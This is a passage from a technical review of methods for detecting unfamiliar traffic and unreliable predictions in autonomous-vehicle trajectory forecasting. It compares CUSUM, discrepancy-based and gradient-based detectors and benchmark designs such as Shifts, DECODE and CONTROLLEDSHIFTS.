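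The researchers then compared detectors over 10,000 runs each, with thresholds set to give every detector the same average time to a false alarm. On ApolloScape, CUSUM detected the change in 3 steps when it used accurate mixtures of Gaussians for both $f$ and $g$. It took 5 steps when it used only the mean and variance of $g$, and 8 when it used a single Gaussian for each density. A Z-score took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50. The Z-score measures how far the latest error is from a moving average, so it is poorly suited to lasting changes, because the average soon adjusts to the new errors.

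The exact delays are less certain than the ranking. For FQA on ApolloScape, the paper gives the divergence between $g$ and $f$ as 0.20 in one place and 1.01 in another. At a threshold of 7, the first value implies a delay of about 35 steps and the second implies 7 steps.

Developers rarely know $g$ in advance, since it describes failures that have not happened yet. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that unfamiliar traffic shifts all errors upwards by at least some amount $\kappa$, and use $f(\epsilon_t-\kappa)$ in place of $g(\epsilon_t)$. They prove that if the true shift is at least $\kappa$, this rule is the best possible for the worst case as the false alarm rate approaches zero.

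The assumed shift must not be too large. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true shift of $\eta$, each error after the change adds on average

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma^2}\left(\eta-\frac{\kappa}{2}\right),$$

which is positive only if $\kappa$ is less than twice the true shift. This fits Guo and colleagues' test with a true shift of 2.5. The detector worked with $\kappa=1$ but failed with $\kappa=5$ and $\kappa=10$.

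### Two levels of normal error

A single density $f$ is also a crude description of familiar traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors fall into a low mode and a high mode. The high mode accounted for 5.9% of GRIP++'s errors on NGSIM and 42.3% of FQA's on ApolloScape. On a drive from a city centre to an airport, errors may be large but normal in the centre and small on the motorway. A detector with one density and one threshold could raise false alarms in the centre or react too slowly on the motorway.

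Their detector assigns each new error to the mode more likely to have produced it and compares $g$ with that mode's density. It keeps a separate total and threshold for each mode. They tested it on simulated error sequences in which the modes alternated in four ways. The table gives the average delay in steps when $g$ is known.

| How the modes alternate | One error density | Two modes |
|---|---|---|
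| One mode throughout | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| New random draw at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Chance of switching depends on the current mode | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| Arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 |

The gain is largest when one mode lasts for a while before the other begins, as in the drive to the airport. In the third row, the average time to a false alarm also rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps.

In a separate test, the detection delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge of $g$, 9.1 with only its mean and variance, and 12.4 with an assumed shift. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 0.035 in all three. Guo and Su define this rate as one divided by the average number of steps to a false alarm, so 0.035 would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,200 steps in the other test, so 0.035 may instead be the share of steps or runs with a false alarm.

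The detector may miss a predictor that starts to fail in easy traffic, because it may assign the growing errors to the high-error mode, where they look normal. The detector's thresholds also fall as recent errors become more spread out. In standard CUSUM theory, the threshold depends only on the tolerated rate of false alarms, so this adjustment is a heuristic that the theory's guarantees do not cover.

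### Detection without a model of the new errors

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model in which traffic is always in a low-error or a high-error state, and the current state determines the chance of each state at the next step. The detector observes only the prediction errors. The model allows successive errors to depend on each other and covers changes in both the size of the errors and how often the states alternate.

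Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced the detector in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* and used it to find faults in power systems. It uses pairs of consecutive errors because a change of pattern can be missed in single errors. For example, the sequences low-low-low-high-high-high and low-high-low-high-low-high contain the same errors but very different pairs.

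The detector collects $m$ errors in a block and measures how far the block's pairs are from those of familiar traffic, using the maximum mean discrepancy $D$:

$$D^2=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are pairs from the block, $Y$ and $Y'$ are pairs from familiar traffic, and $k$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical pairs and close to 0 for distant ones. If the block is ordinary, its pairs are about as similar to the familiar ones as to each other, and $D$ is near zero. The running total is

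$$W_j=\max(0,\;W_{j-1}+D_j-\zeta),$$

where $j$ counts the blocks and the offset $\zeta$ allows for chance variation.

The density $g$ no longer appears, so developers don't have to assume anything about the shape of the new errors. They still need a rough idea of the smallest change worth detecting, because $\zeta$ must be smaller than the discrepancy the change causes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this detector has the same kind of trade-off as CUSUM. As the threshold rises, the delay grows at most in proportion to it, while the time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially. However, their proof assumes that the blocks are long enough for the offset $\zeta$ to exceed a noise term. For blocks of $m$ errors, this term is at least $\sqrt{2/(m-1)}$, even when the distribution of familiar pairs is known exactly. Guo and Su use an offset of 0.05 and blocks of 50 errors, for which the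 noise term is at least 0.20. To satisfy the assumption with that offset, each block would need more than 800 errors, or 80 seconds of driving at ten errors per second.

They also set $\zeta$ to the average discrepancy of familiar blocks. In familiar traffic, the increases and decreases then cancel out on average, so the total has no downward drift to keep it near zero. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover the settings they tested, so we have to judge the detector by its experimental results.

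These again come from altered tracks. Shifting the tracks by about half a metre raised the average error by 148%. The table compares the three generations of detector. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of familiar cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the shifted ones.

| Detector | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with one error density (2024) | 0.85 / 41% | 0.79 / 48% | 0.73 / 56% |
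| CUSUM with two modes (2025) | 0.88 / 36% | 0.82 / 43% | 0.77 / 51% |
| Discrepancy of pairs (2026) | 0.93 / 24% | 0.89 / 31% | 0.84 / 39% |

The newest detector performs best on every dataset, but a setting that flags 39% of familiar cases as unfamiliar would hardly be usable in a car in dense city traffic.

Its average delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the two-mode detector and 36.2 for the original. But the published algorithm can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block, so for changes at random times its delay would average about 25 steps even if it always raised the alarm at the first opportunity. The paper's notes on computing time mention a sliding window, so the experiments may have updated the discrepancy at every step, but Zhang and colleagues' analysis does not cover that case. The paper also reports these delays for an average time to a false alarm of "about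 2" without giving a unit.

When $g$ was unknown, the 2024 rule with an assumed shift was just as fast, at 16.4 steps compared with 16.7. The simple rule seems to be enough for changes that only make errors larger. The newer detector should be more useful when the pattern of errors changes, or when developers cannot guess the size of the shift.

None of the three papers tested its detector in a new city or in new weather. The altered tracks more than doubled the prediction error in two of the papers, whereas the error on *Shifts* rose by only about 30%. A smaller rise would take longer to detect. An unfamiliar scene that the predictor handles well would not trigger an alarm. This is an advantage when the aim is to warn of bad predictions, but a drawback when it is to find new kinds of scene.

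### Forecasting the past

When a car forecasts motion, it already has a few seconds of each road user's track. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses this track to test the predictor without waiting to see what happens next. It cuts the track in half, forecasts the second half from the first, and compares the forecast with the recorded motion.

The original decoder forecasts the future from a full track, so the researchers train a new one for this task. They freeze the encoder, which leaves the car's actual predictions unchanged. In *Shifts*, each track has 25 observed positions, and the encoder takes 25 as input. Here it receives only the first 12, so the method fills in extra positions between them. This makes the car appear to move at about half its real speed, both in training and in use.

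Like the original decoder, the new one outputs a mixture of Gaussians. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true second half, $x_{\text{past},2}$, given the features $z$ of the first:

$$L_{\text{past}}=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(z)\,\mathcal{N}\big(x_{\text{past},2}\mid\mu_k(z),\Sigma_k(z)\big).$$

The score for unfamiliarity is the length of the loss gradient,

$$S=\left\lVert\nabla_{h_L}L_{\text{past}}\right\rVert_2,$$

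where $h_L$ is the list of numbers that enters the decoder's last layer. The gradient measures how strongly the loss would react to a small change in these numbers. Computing the whole score took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step in a simulator.

A large loss is not the same as a large gradient. For example, a decoder's last layer might output its two inputs unchanged, as a predicted position and a spread. The table leaves out a constant in the loss.

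| Forecast | Error | Predicted spread | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 m | 2 m | 1.19 | 0.5 |
| Confident | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.19 | 2.0 |

The confident forecast has the lower loss but a gradient four times larger. The gradient therefore depends more than the loss does on how much precision the decoder assigned to its forecast.

This difference was decisive on *Shifts*. De Vita and colleagues compared the loss with gradients taken at three places in the network. They also replaced forecasting with filling in randomly hidden positions and with reconstructing the whole track. The table gives the AUROC for separating shifted from familiar scenes.

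| Task | Loss | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at scene features | Gradient for all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the second half | 0.510 | 0.713 | 0.602 | 0.587 |
| Fill in hidden positions | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.575 |
| Reconstruct the track | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.563 | 0.573 |

The loss distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones no better than guessing, so forecasts of the past were about as good in both. Only the forecasting task combined with the gradient at the last layer gave the result of 0.713. With the other two tasks, the last layer was the worst of the three places to take the gradient. A developer with no shifted scenes to test on would have had no obvious way to find the right combination.

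Feature collapse can affect this score too. If the encoder maps a wrong-way driver to the same features as an ordinary car, the new decoder will forecast the second half of a steady track accurately, and the gradient will probably be small.

### When the warning sign reverses

De Vita and colleagues also tested unfamiliar behaviour, using the first version of the Argoverse dataset. They removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and treated the removed behaviour as unfamiliar. They defined fast driving as a top speed above the median, so excluding it removed about half of the tracks. The table compares the AUROC of the gradient score with that of the best of three standard detectors fitted to the encoder's features.

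| Removed from training | Best detector on features | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 0.610 | 0.713 |
| Left turns | 0.552 | 0.703 |
| Fast driving | 0.708 | 0.792 |

However, the gradient was often smaller for the unfamiliar scenes than for the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on *Shifts*. The results also varied more between training runs. The researchers suspect that training did not converge properly, because the final loss was still high after they had removed so many tracks. A poorly trained decoder may predict very wide spreads for behaviour missing from its training data, and wide spreads make the gradient small.

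A fixed alarm rule is unreliable if unfamiliar scenes can have either larger or smaller gradients than familiar ones. On *Shifts*, a car could raise an alarm whenever the gradient is larger than in 99% of familiar scenes. Where unfamiliar scenes have smaller gradients, this rule would flag familiar scenes more often than unfamiliar ones. A detector that reaches an AUROC of 0.713 by treating small gradients as suspicious would score only 0.287 if it treated large ones as suspicious. The developer needs examples of unfamiliar scenes to find the right direction before setting the rule. Even then, the direction could differ for another kind of shift or change when the decoder is retrained.

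An alarm for gradients that are unusually large or unusually small would avoid this choice, much as the typicality test does for densities. It would catch fewer unfamiliar scenes at the same false alarm rate, because it would have to allow for false alarms at both ends. Guo and Su's 2026 detector could also use the gradient scores in place of prediction errors. Its discrepancy rises whether the scores grow or shrink, and the scores are available without waiting to observe the future motion, but the detector would still need a block of scores before it could raise an alarm.

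## How well the signals separate familiar from shifted scenes

The gradient score reaches an AUROC of about 0.71 on *Shifts*, while DECODE's flows reach 0.988. The two figures come from very different tests, and much of the gap depends on how the researchers chose the shifted scenes.

### Four ways to build a shifted test

To measure an AUROC, researchers need a set of scenes that they can label as shifted. There are four common ways to get one.

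| Method | Example | Other differences from the training scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Use another dataset | DECODE's roundabouts, motorways and junctions | Recording equipment, track processing, map detail |
| Use other cities or weather | *Shifts* | Local road design, mix of traffic |
| Remove a manoeuvre from training | Argoverse without right turns | Few, but the predictor has less to learn from |
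| Hold out the extremes of a measured property | Waymo scenes with the highest risk scores | Anything that tends to go with the property |

The label applies to the whole group, so some "shifted" scenes may be perfectly ordinary. Suppose a share $s$ of them looks exactly like familiar traffic and a detector gives all the others a higher score than any familiar scene. Its AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-s)\cdot 1+s\cdot 0.5=1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

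If half of the shifted scenes are ordinary, even a detector that ranks every unusual scene above all the familiar ones has an AUROC of only 0.75, because it can only guess on the ordinary half. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the detector is weak or that the shift is mild.

When De Vita and colleagues removed right turns from the training data, they may have removed other tracks too. To label turns in Argoverse, they add up the cross products of successive steps in each track, which gives a positive total for left turns and a negative one for right turns. As printed, their rule for the right-turn experiment removes every track with a total below 1. That would include nearly straight tracks, because a car that moves one metre per step reaches only about 1.6 in a full 90-degree left turn. If they applied the rule literally, the predictor learned almost entirely from left turns, which would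 help explain why its training went badly.

The sum also seems to cover the whole track, including the three seconds the predictor has to forecast. If so, some cars would count as unfamiliar because of a turn they had not yet begun, and a detector that receives only the first two seconds could hardly recognise them.

### What the *Shifts* test contains

The motion prediction part of *Shifts* has 600,000 ten-second scenes from Yandex's self-driving cars in six places. The standard split uses about three quarters of them.

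| Part | Familiar scenes (Moscow, dry) | Shifted scenes | Places in the shifted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 388,406 | 0 | |
| Development | 27,036 | 9,569 | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin |
| Test | 26,865 | 9,939 | Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv |

Shifted scenes make up 27% of the test set. All of them come from new cities, and two thirds come from Ann Arbor. Weather plays a small part in the shift, although papers often describe it as one of city and weather. Before the split, the test data include 5,726 scenes with rain, sleet or snow, but the split leaves out 3,669 of these, all from Moscow. The other five places have 2,057 in total, so at least 79% of the shifted test scenes are dry.

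Two other features of the data make detection harder. Malinin and colleagues oversampled scenes in which the fleet's own predictor had made mistakes, so the Moscow scenes include an unusual amount of difficult traffic. Cars in the shifted scenes, meanwhile, often do nothing unusual. In the test data from all six places, 433,576 vehicles are labeled "stationary", compared with about 475,000 labels for movement in any direction. A parked car in Ann Arbor behaves much like one in Moscow, although the map around it may differ.

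### Detection scores on *Shifts*

De Vita and colleagues (2026) compare their gradient score with the published results of earlier methods. The table also includes the other scores that Wiederer and colleagues tried with their own predictor in 2023. Malinin and colleagues' baselines apply robust imitative planning to two kinds of network: a simple recurrent network that imitates recorded driving, and the deep imitative model, which uses a normalizing flow to generate paths.

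| Score for unfamiliarity | Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Low average path confidence | Recurrent network, single | 0.528 |
| Low average path confidence | Recurrent network, ensemble of five | 0.521 |
| Low average path confidence | Deep imitative model, single | 0.518 |
| Low average path confidence | Deep imitative model, ensemble of five | 0.509 |
| Wide predicted spread | Wiederer and colleagues' | 0.503 |
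| Low average path confidence | Wiederer and colleagues' | 0.546 |
| Gaussian process variance | Wiederer and colleagues' | 0.526 |
| Estimated prediction error | Wiederer and colleagues' | 0.523 |
| Gaussian mixture over scene features | Wiederer and colleagues' | 0.568 |
| Gradient of the forecasting loss | Wiederer and colleagues' encoder, new decoder | 0.710 |

Most of these scores are close to random guessing. With this many test scenes, a useless detector's AUROC would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.003, so 0.528 probably reflects a real difference between the groups, but one far too small for a car to use.

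The ensembles did no better than single networks. This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems, because the score in the table averages the members' confidence and ignores their disagreement. Malinin and colleagues also tried lowering a path's confidence when the members disagree about it. For the ensemble of five recurrent networks, this lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.514. Their best variant, which added dropout, reached 0.545. On the development set, which covers different cities, some variants scored below 0.5, with a low of 0.467, meaning they were slightly more confident in the new cities than in Moscow.

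Similar signals worked much better on the same benchmark's translation task. The translation models were trained mainly on news and parliamentary text, and their uncertainty separated Reddit posts from news with an AUROC of 0.80. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the motion prediction scores may be low because aleatoric uncertainty is large everywhere, in Moscow as well as in the new cities. That would fit their choice of difficult scenes.

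Small changes to the predictor can affect detection as much as the choice of detector does. When Wiederer and colleagues fixed the width of the predicted distributions and retrained the network, their Gaussian mixture's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.593. That gain is slightly larger than the mixture's lead over the next-best score on the original predictor.

The improvement from the mixture to the gradient score is much larger, and both use the same encoder. The encoder must therefore preserve more information about the shift than the mixture extracts, unless the improvement comes mainly from comparing the forecast with the second half of the track, which only the gradient method does.

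It is hard to tell from an AUROC of 0.71 how useful an alarm would be. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that flags 5% of familiar scenes would catch about 19% of shifted ones. The AUROC would also be 0.71 if 58% of the shifted scenes were ordinary and scored like familiar ones, while the rest scored above every familiar scene. The same alarm would then catch 45% of shifted scenes, and it would be far more useful because the scenes it missed would be ordinary ones that need no warning.

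### Why DECODE's flows score so much higher

Li and colleagues took about 2,000 validation scenes from each of their three German datasets. For each flow, scenes from its own dataset counted as familiar and scenes from the other two as shifted. The figure of 0.988 is the average AUROC across the three flows.

The score is high partly because DECODE's road types are so easy to tell apart that the share $s$ of shifted scenes that look ordinary is close to zero. In *Shifts*, the familiar and shifted scenes contain the same mixture of junctions, straight roads and parked cars.

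"Familiar" is also defined much more narrowly in DECODE, where each flow describes a single kind of road. The Gaussian mixture had to cover everything in 388,406 scenes from a large city, which makes other traffic less likely to look unfamiliar. This breadth is not a fault in the training set, since a predictor trained on more varied traffic should also cope better elsewhere.

The average also combines easy comparisons with harder ones. Li and colleagues report that the junction flow separates the domains least well, because it gives many roundabout and junction scenes similar likelihoods. If the other two flows were perfect, its AUROC would be 0.964. Half of its shifted scenes are motorways, and if it also separated those perfectly, its AUROC against roundabouts alone would be 0.93. Adding more motorway scenes to the test would raise the score without any change to the flow.

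Choosing between flows works better than applying a threshold to one of them. When Li and colleagues assigned each scene to the flow that gave it the highest likelihood, only 12 of 6,001 scenes were misassigned. Ten were junctions assigned to the roundabout flow, and two were roundabouts assigned to the junction flow. No motorway scenes were misassigned. However, this method only works when one of the flows has learned the scene's domain.

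### Recognising the dataset instead of the driving

DECODE's three domains come from three separate datasets, so the flows may partly be detecting differences between the recordings. Datasets can differ in track smoothing, the number of distant road users included and the level of map detail. Li and colleagues converted the maps to Waymo's format, which removes some of these differences but probably not all. If the training and validation scenes also come from the same few sites, a flow could score well by learning what those sites look like.

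Results on prediction accuracy suggest that such differences can matter. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on the larger Waymo dataset, then did the reverse. All three predicted poorly when trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, which surprised Yao and colleagues. If the problem were only a lack of variety, training on the larger dataset should have helped. One possible explanation is that the two companies collect and process their data differently, and a detector could pick up on those same differences.

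This objection applies less to *Shifts*, because one company's cars recorded all six places and its own cartographers made the maps. This consistency may be another reason detectors score so low on it.

Li and colleagues also tested DECODE on two kinds of driving in the same place. They simulated traffic at Mcity, a test site with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts, and trained DECODE first on normal driving and then on conflicts between more aggressive or negligent drivers. The flows assigned 98.6% of the 2,489 test scenes to the right group. The road layout cannot explain this result, so the features must reflect how the cars move.

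The result is encouraging, but the simulator produces conflicts by adding particular mechanisms for human negligence, which are less varied than real mistakes, and the flows may have learned the traces of those mechanisms. Each flow was also trained on examples from its own group, so the conflicts were already familiar to DECODE.

The flows detected 504 of 513 conflicts and wrongly flagged 25 of 1,976 normal scenes. Conflicts made up a fifth of the test scenes, far more than on real roads. If only one scene in a thousand were a conflict, the same error rates would produce about 13 false alarms for every conflict detected.

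A direct test would use roundabouts that another team recorded elsewhere. If the roundabout flow scored them about as familiar as new scenes from its own dataset, it would have learned something general about roundabouts. If it scored them as low as junctions, much of the 0.988 could come from features specific to its dataset's recordings.

### One dataset, three shifts

Another solution is to create the shift within a single dataset, so the equipment and format stay the same. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this with about 45,000 Waymo scenes. For each of three measured properties, they held out scenes from an extreme part of the range for testing and trained on the rest. They also added a random split as a control.

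The first split is based on background road users, which do not affect what the self-driving car does. Human annotators had already marked which road users matter in each scene. Navarro and colleagues held out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, then deleted those road users from the test scenes. Ideally, this would not change the predictions.

The second split holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as those where several vehicles may cross the car's path. The third split, based on road layout, turns each map into a graph, describes the graph's structure with a list of numbers, and sorts the maps into ten clusters. Its test set consists of the most uniform and clearly separated clusters, which contain mostly long, straight roads.

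Navarro and colleagues trained five predictors on each split. One receives the track of the vehicle it predicts but no map or information about other road users. The table gives the average percentage change from familiar to held-out scenes. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one. The collision rate is the share in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's true path.

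| Split | minADE, all five | minADE, track only | minADE, other four | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| Background road users | +23.8 | +6.5 | +28.1 | +26.3 | −21.9 |
| Safety relevance | +13.6 | +8.0 | +15.0 | +2.0 | +25.6 |
| Road layout | +12.7 | +0.4 | +15.8 | +8.5 | −5.4 |

The control barely changed, so the losses in the other rows come from the choice of test scenes. Deleting other road users cannot change the track-only predictor's input, so its 6.5% rise in error must mean that vehicles in crowded scenes move in ways that are harder to predict. The other four predictors' error rose by 28%, and most of that probably comes from the change in the vehicles' surroundings. With new road layouts, the track-only predictor's error hardly rose, so the vehicles' movements were no harder to predict. The predictors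 that use maps did worse because the maps were unfamiliar.

The collision rate fell by 22% in the first split even though the predicted paths became less accurate. The test deleted road users, leaving fewer to hit, which probably explains part of the drop. In the road-layout split, straight roads offer fewer chances to cross another vehicle's path. In the safety-relevant scenes, collisions rose by 26% while the miss rate barely changed, so the miss rate alone would have made this shift look nearly harmless.

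A predictor can lose little accuracy and still predict poorly. The track-only predictor lost the least accuracy in all three splits, but on the scenes with deleted road users its minADE was 5.13 m, compared with 1.13 m for Wayformer, the most accurate of the five predictors.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per split. On familiar scenes, the track-only predictor's minADE ranged from 2.70 m to 4.82 m across splits. The training sets overlap heavily, so some of that variation probably comes from randomness in training.

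The three splits seem to test different things. Two random selections of 15% of the scenes would share about 8% of their combined scenes. The road-layout test set shares 9% with each of the other two, about what chance would give. The test sets for background road users and safety relevance share only 1%, so scenes crowded with irrelevant road users are rarely risky.

Navarro and colleagues measured how well the predictors performed, but did not test whether any detector could recognise the held-out scenes. Their splits would be well suited to such a test, if used with care. In the first split, a detector could succeed just by detecting the absence of parked cars. The road-layout split would be a demanding test for density models, because the training scenes are complicated and the held-out ones are simple. As with the photographs and house numbers, a flow might assign a higher likelihood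 to the straight roads than to the scenes it was trained on, which would give an AUROC below 0.5.

### What a fair test of a fallback needs

A detector that tells known domains apart may still fail to recognise a new one, so a test of DECODE's fallback has to include a domain with no specialised model. Li and colleagues included two such domains, motorways and junctions, in their experiment with a single roundabout model.

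Testing with one specialised model is not enough, however, because DECODE judges a scene by the highest density that any of its flows assigns, and adding a flow can raise that maximum but never lower it. Suppose each flow has an independent 5% chance of wrongly scoring an unfamiliar scene as part of its own domain. At least one flow would then make this error in 14% of unfamiliar scenes with three flows, and in 64% with twenty. A fallback that works with one specialised model could therefore fail with many. The test should hold out each domain in turn and use every model except the one for that domain.

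Developers also need to avoid using the held-out domain to make any choice, including the value of the general model's constant evidence $e_0$. *Shifts* is a good example because its development and test sets come from different cities. A team can tune its detector on Innopolis and Modiin, then test whether the settings still work in Ann Arbor.

The test also needs familiar scenes. Wang and colleagues note that researchers who adapt a model to a new domain generally measure its accuracy only in that domain. If a fallback test likewise covered only unfamiliar scenes, a system that always used its general model would pass. Testing DECODE on roundabouts from a new site would show whether it still uses its roundabout model when it should.

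The held-out domain should also be hard to distinguish from the known ones, so roundabouts in a country where drivers yield differently would be a better choice than motorways. At least one held-out domain should be unfamiliar to the general model too, such as a country where people drive on the left. The general model learned only from US cities, so falling back on it there might not help.

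## How well the signals track prediction errors and crashes

A signal that detects new cities may still be a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. A novelty alarm misses wrong predictions in familiar scenes and flags accurate predictions in unfamiliar ones.

| Scene | Prediction | Example | Novelty alarm | Alarm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | A car follows its lane in the city that supplied the training data | No | No |
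| Familiar | Wrong | A car changes lane, but every predicted path stays in the old one | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | Right | A parked car in a new city stays parked | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | A car drives the wrong way down a motorway, but the predicted paths follow the lane direction | Yes | Yes |

Wiederer and colleagues show one familiar scene in which their predictor missed a lane change and another in which it missed a right turn.

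### A curve for ranking predictions

AUROC can measure how well a score separates good predictions from bad ones, but it requires a threshold for how large an error counts as bad. An error-retention curve, which needs no such threshold, plots the average error that would remain if the car handed its most uncertain predictions to a helper who always knows the true path.

Suppose five scenes have errors of 4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 m, and uncertainty scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The average error is 1.6 m. The second scene has the highest uncertainty, so the car hands it over first. Its error becomes zero, and the average over all five scenes falls to 1.2 m. The table compares this order with the best possible one and with the average result of a random order.

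| Scenes handed over | By uncertainty | By true error | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 m | 1.60 m | 1.60 m |
| 1 | 1.20 m | 0.80 m | 1.28 m |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.96 m |
| 3 | 0.28 m | 0.20 m | 0.64 m |
| 4 | 0.08 m | 0.08 m | 0.32 m |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.552 | 0.456 | 0.800 |

A smaller area is better. The uncertainty scores achieve 72% of the possible gain over a random order:

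$$\text{share of possible gain}=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{score}}}{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{perfect}}}=\frac{0.800-0.552}{0.800-0.456}=0.72.$$

Dividing the area by the average error corrects for differences in accuracy, as with Marvi and colleagues' results. A random order then always gives 0.50.

### Estimating the error directly

Wiederer and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the prediction error from the scene features, a method called error regression. They froze the predictor, recorded its probability-weighted error on each training example, and trained the network to output the logarithm of that error. The network has 5,712 parameters and takes 0.09 milliseconds to run.

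The table compares it with other scores on the *Shifts* test set. The first four rows are the benchmark's baselines, which use low average path confidence as their uncertainty score. The other rows use Wiederer and colleagues' predictor.

| Predictor and score | Average error | Area | Area ÷ average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, single | 1.16 m | 0.293 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent network, ensemble of five | 1.08 m | 0.258 | 0.24 |
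| Deep imitative model, single | 1.62 m | 0.458 | 0.28 |
| Deep imitative model, ensemble of five | 1.49 m | 0.411 | 0.28 |
| Estimated error | 1.07 m | 0.232 | 0.22 |
| Wide predicted spread | 1.07 m | 0.244 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process variance | 1.07 m | 0.265 | 0.25 |
| Low average path confidence | 1.07 m | 0.440 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian mixture over scene features | 1.07 m | 0.440 | 0.41 |

For this predictor, a random order gives an area of 0.536 and a perfect order gives 0.190. Error regression achieves 88% of the possible improvement over a random order. The width of the predicted distributions achieves 84% and needs no extra network, although it detected shifted scenes no better than guessing. The Gaussian mixture detected shift best of these five scores but achieves only 28% here.

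Even a perfect detector of shifted scenes would do badly on this test. The average error is 1.03 m on familiar scenes and 1.23 m on shifted ones, and the overall average of 1.07 m implies that about 20% of the predictions come from shifted scenes. If the car handed over all the shifted scenes first, but otherwise in random order, the area would shrink by

$$\frac{s(1-s)(e_{\text{shifted}}-e_{\text{familiar}})}{2}=\frac{0.20\times0.80\times0.20}{2}\approx0.016,$$

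where $s$ is the shifted share and $e$ the average error of each group. That is about 5% of the possible gain. The mixture does better than this, so its density must reflect more than the change of city. Perhaps rare scenes are also harder to predict within Moscow.

Novelty is a weak warning of errors for a broad model in a similar city, but a good one for a narrow, specialised model that meets very different traffic. For example, DECODE's roundabout model had an error of about 0.5 m on roundabouts and 66 m on motorways. In a mixture of the two, a detector that only recognised motorways would flag the cases that account for nearly all of the error.

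Error regression ranked predictions almost as well on the shifted scenes as on the familiar ones, even though the network learned only from familiar scenes. The area divided by the average error was 0.22 in both groups.

Part of its success may come from telling parked cars from fast-moving ones. A parked car is nearly always easy to predict, while a prediction for a fast car can be wrong by many metres. *Shifts* contains many stationary vehicles, so a score based only on speed could rank predictions fairly well. Comparing the learned scores with a speed-only score would show how much they add.

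### Training uncertainty to follow error

The predictor itself can also learn to be uncertain when it is wrong. Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, added a second loss for this purpose. It sorts the training predictions into four groups by whether the error is low or high and whether the predictor is certain or uncertain:

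$$L=-\log\frac{n_{\text{low, certain}}+n_{\text{high, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{low, certain}}+n_{\text{low, uncertain}}+n_{\text{high, certain}}+n_{\text{high, uncertain}}}.$$

If seven of ten predictions are in the two desirable groups, the loss is 0.36. With nine, it is 0.11.

Plain counts provide no gradient to train on, so the method replaces them with smooth quantities. Each prediction has a certainty $c$ between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent converts its error to the same range. For example, a prediction that is wrong by 1 m has a converted error of 0.76. With a certainty of 0.9, it adds $0.76\times0.9=0.69$ to the "high, certain" group. If training lowers the certainty to 0.5, the prediction adds $0.76\times0.5=0.38$ to the "high, uncertain" group, which reduces the loss.

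Kose and colleagues tested this on *Shifts* with the same two kinds of baseline network. Their baseline results differ from those in the table above (the single recurrent network has a retention area of 0.416 instead of 0.293), so their results can be safely compared only with each other. These are the results for the recurrent network.

| Measure | Usual training | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
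| Average error | 1.481 m | 1.456 m |
| Correlation between uncertainty and error | 0.482 | 0.565 |
| AUROC for errors above 1.6 m | 0.763 | 0.813 |
| Retention area | 0.416 | 0.330 |
| Area ÷ average error | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The average error barely changed, so nearly all the gain in retention came from a better ranking. An ensemble of three ordinary networks improved the ratio in the last row only to 0.27. The AUROC may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers used the same limit of 1.6 m to define a high error during training.

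Uncertainty tracked error at least as closely on the shifted scenes as on familiar ones. The correlation rose from 0.529 to 0.624 on shifted scenes and from 0.476 to 0.557 on familiar scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues had found that the correlation tended to fall when they shuffled tracks or deleted lanes. Real changes of city and weather seem to weaken it less than these artificial faults.

The extra loss can make predictions worse because it rewards a predictor for being uncertain about a bad path as well as for being certain about a good one. Its first version raised the recurrent network's average error from 1.48 m to 1.88 m, a 27% increase that the researchers describe as slight. They eliminated the increase by giving three times as much weight to predictions that are both accurate and certain.

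### Comparing scores across predictors and places

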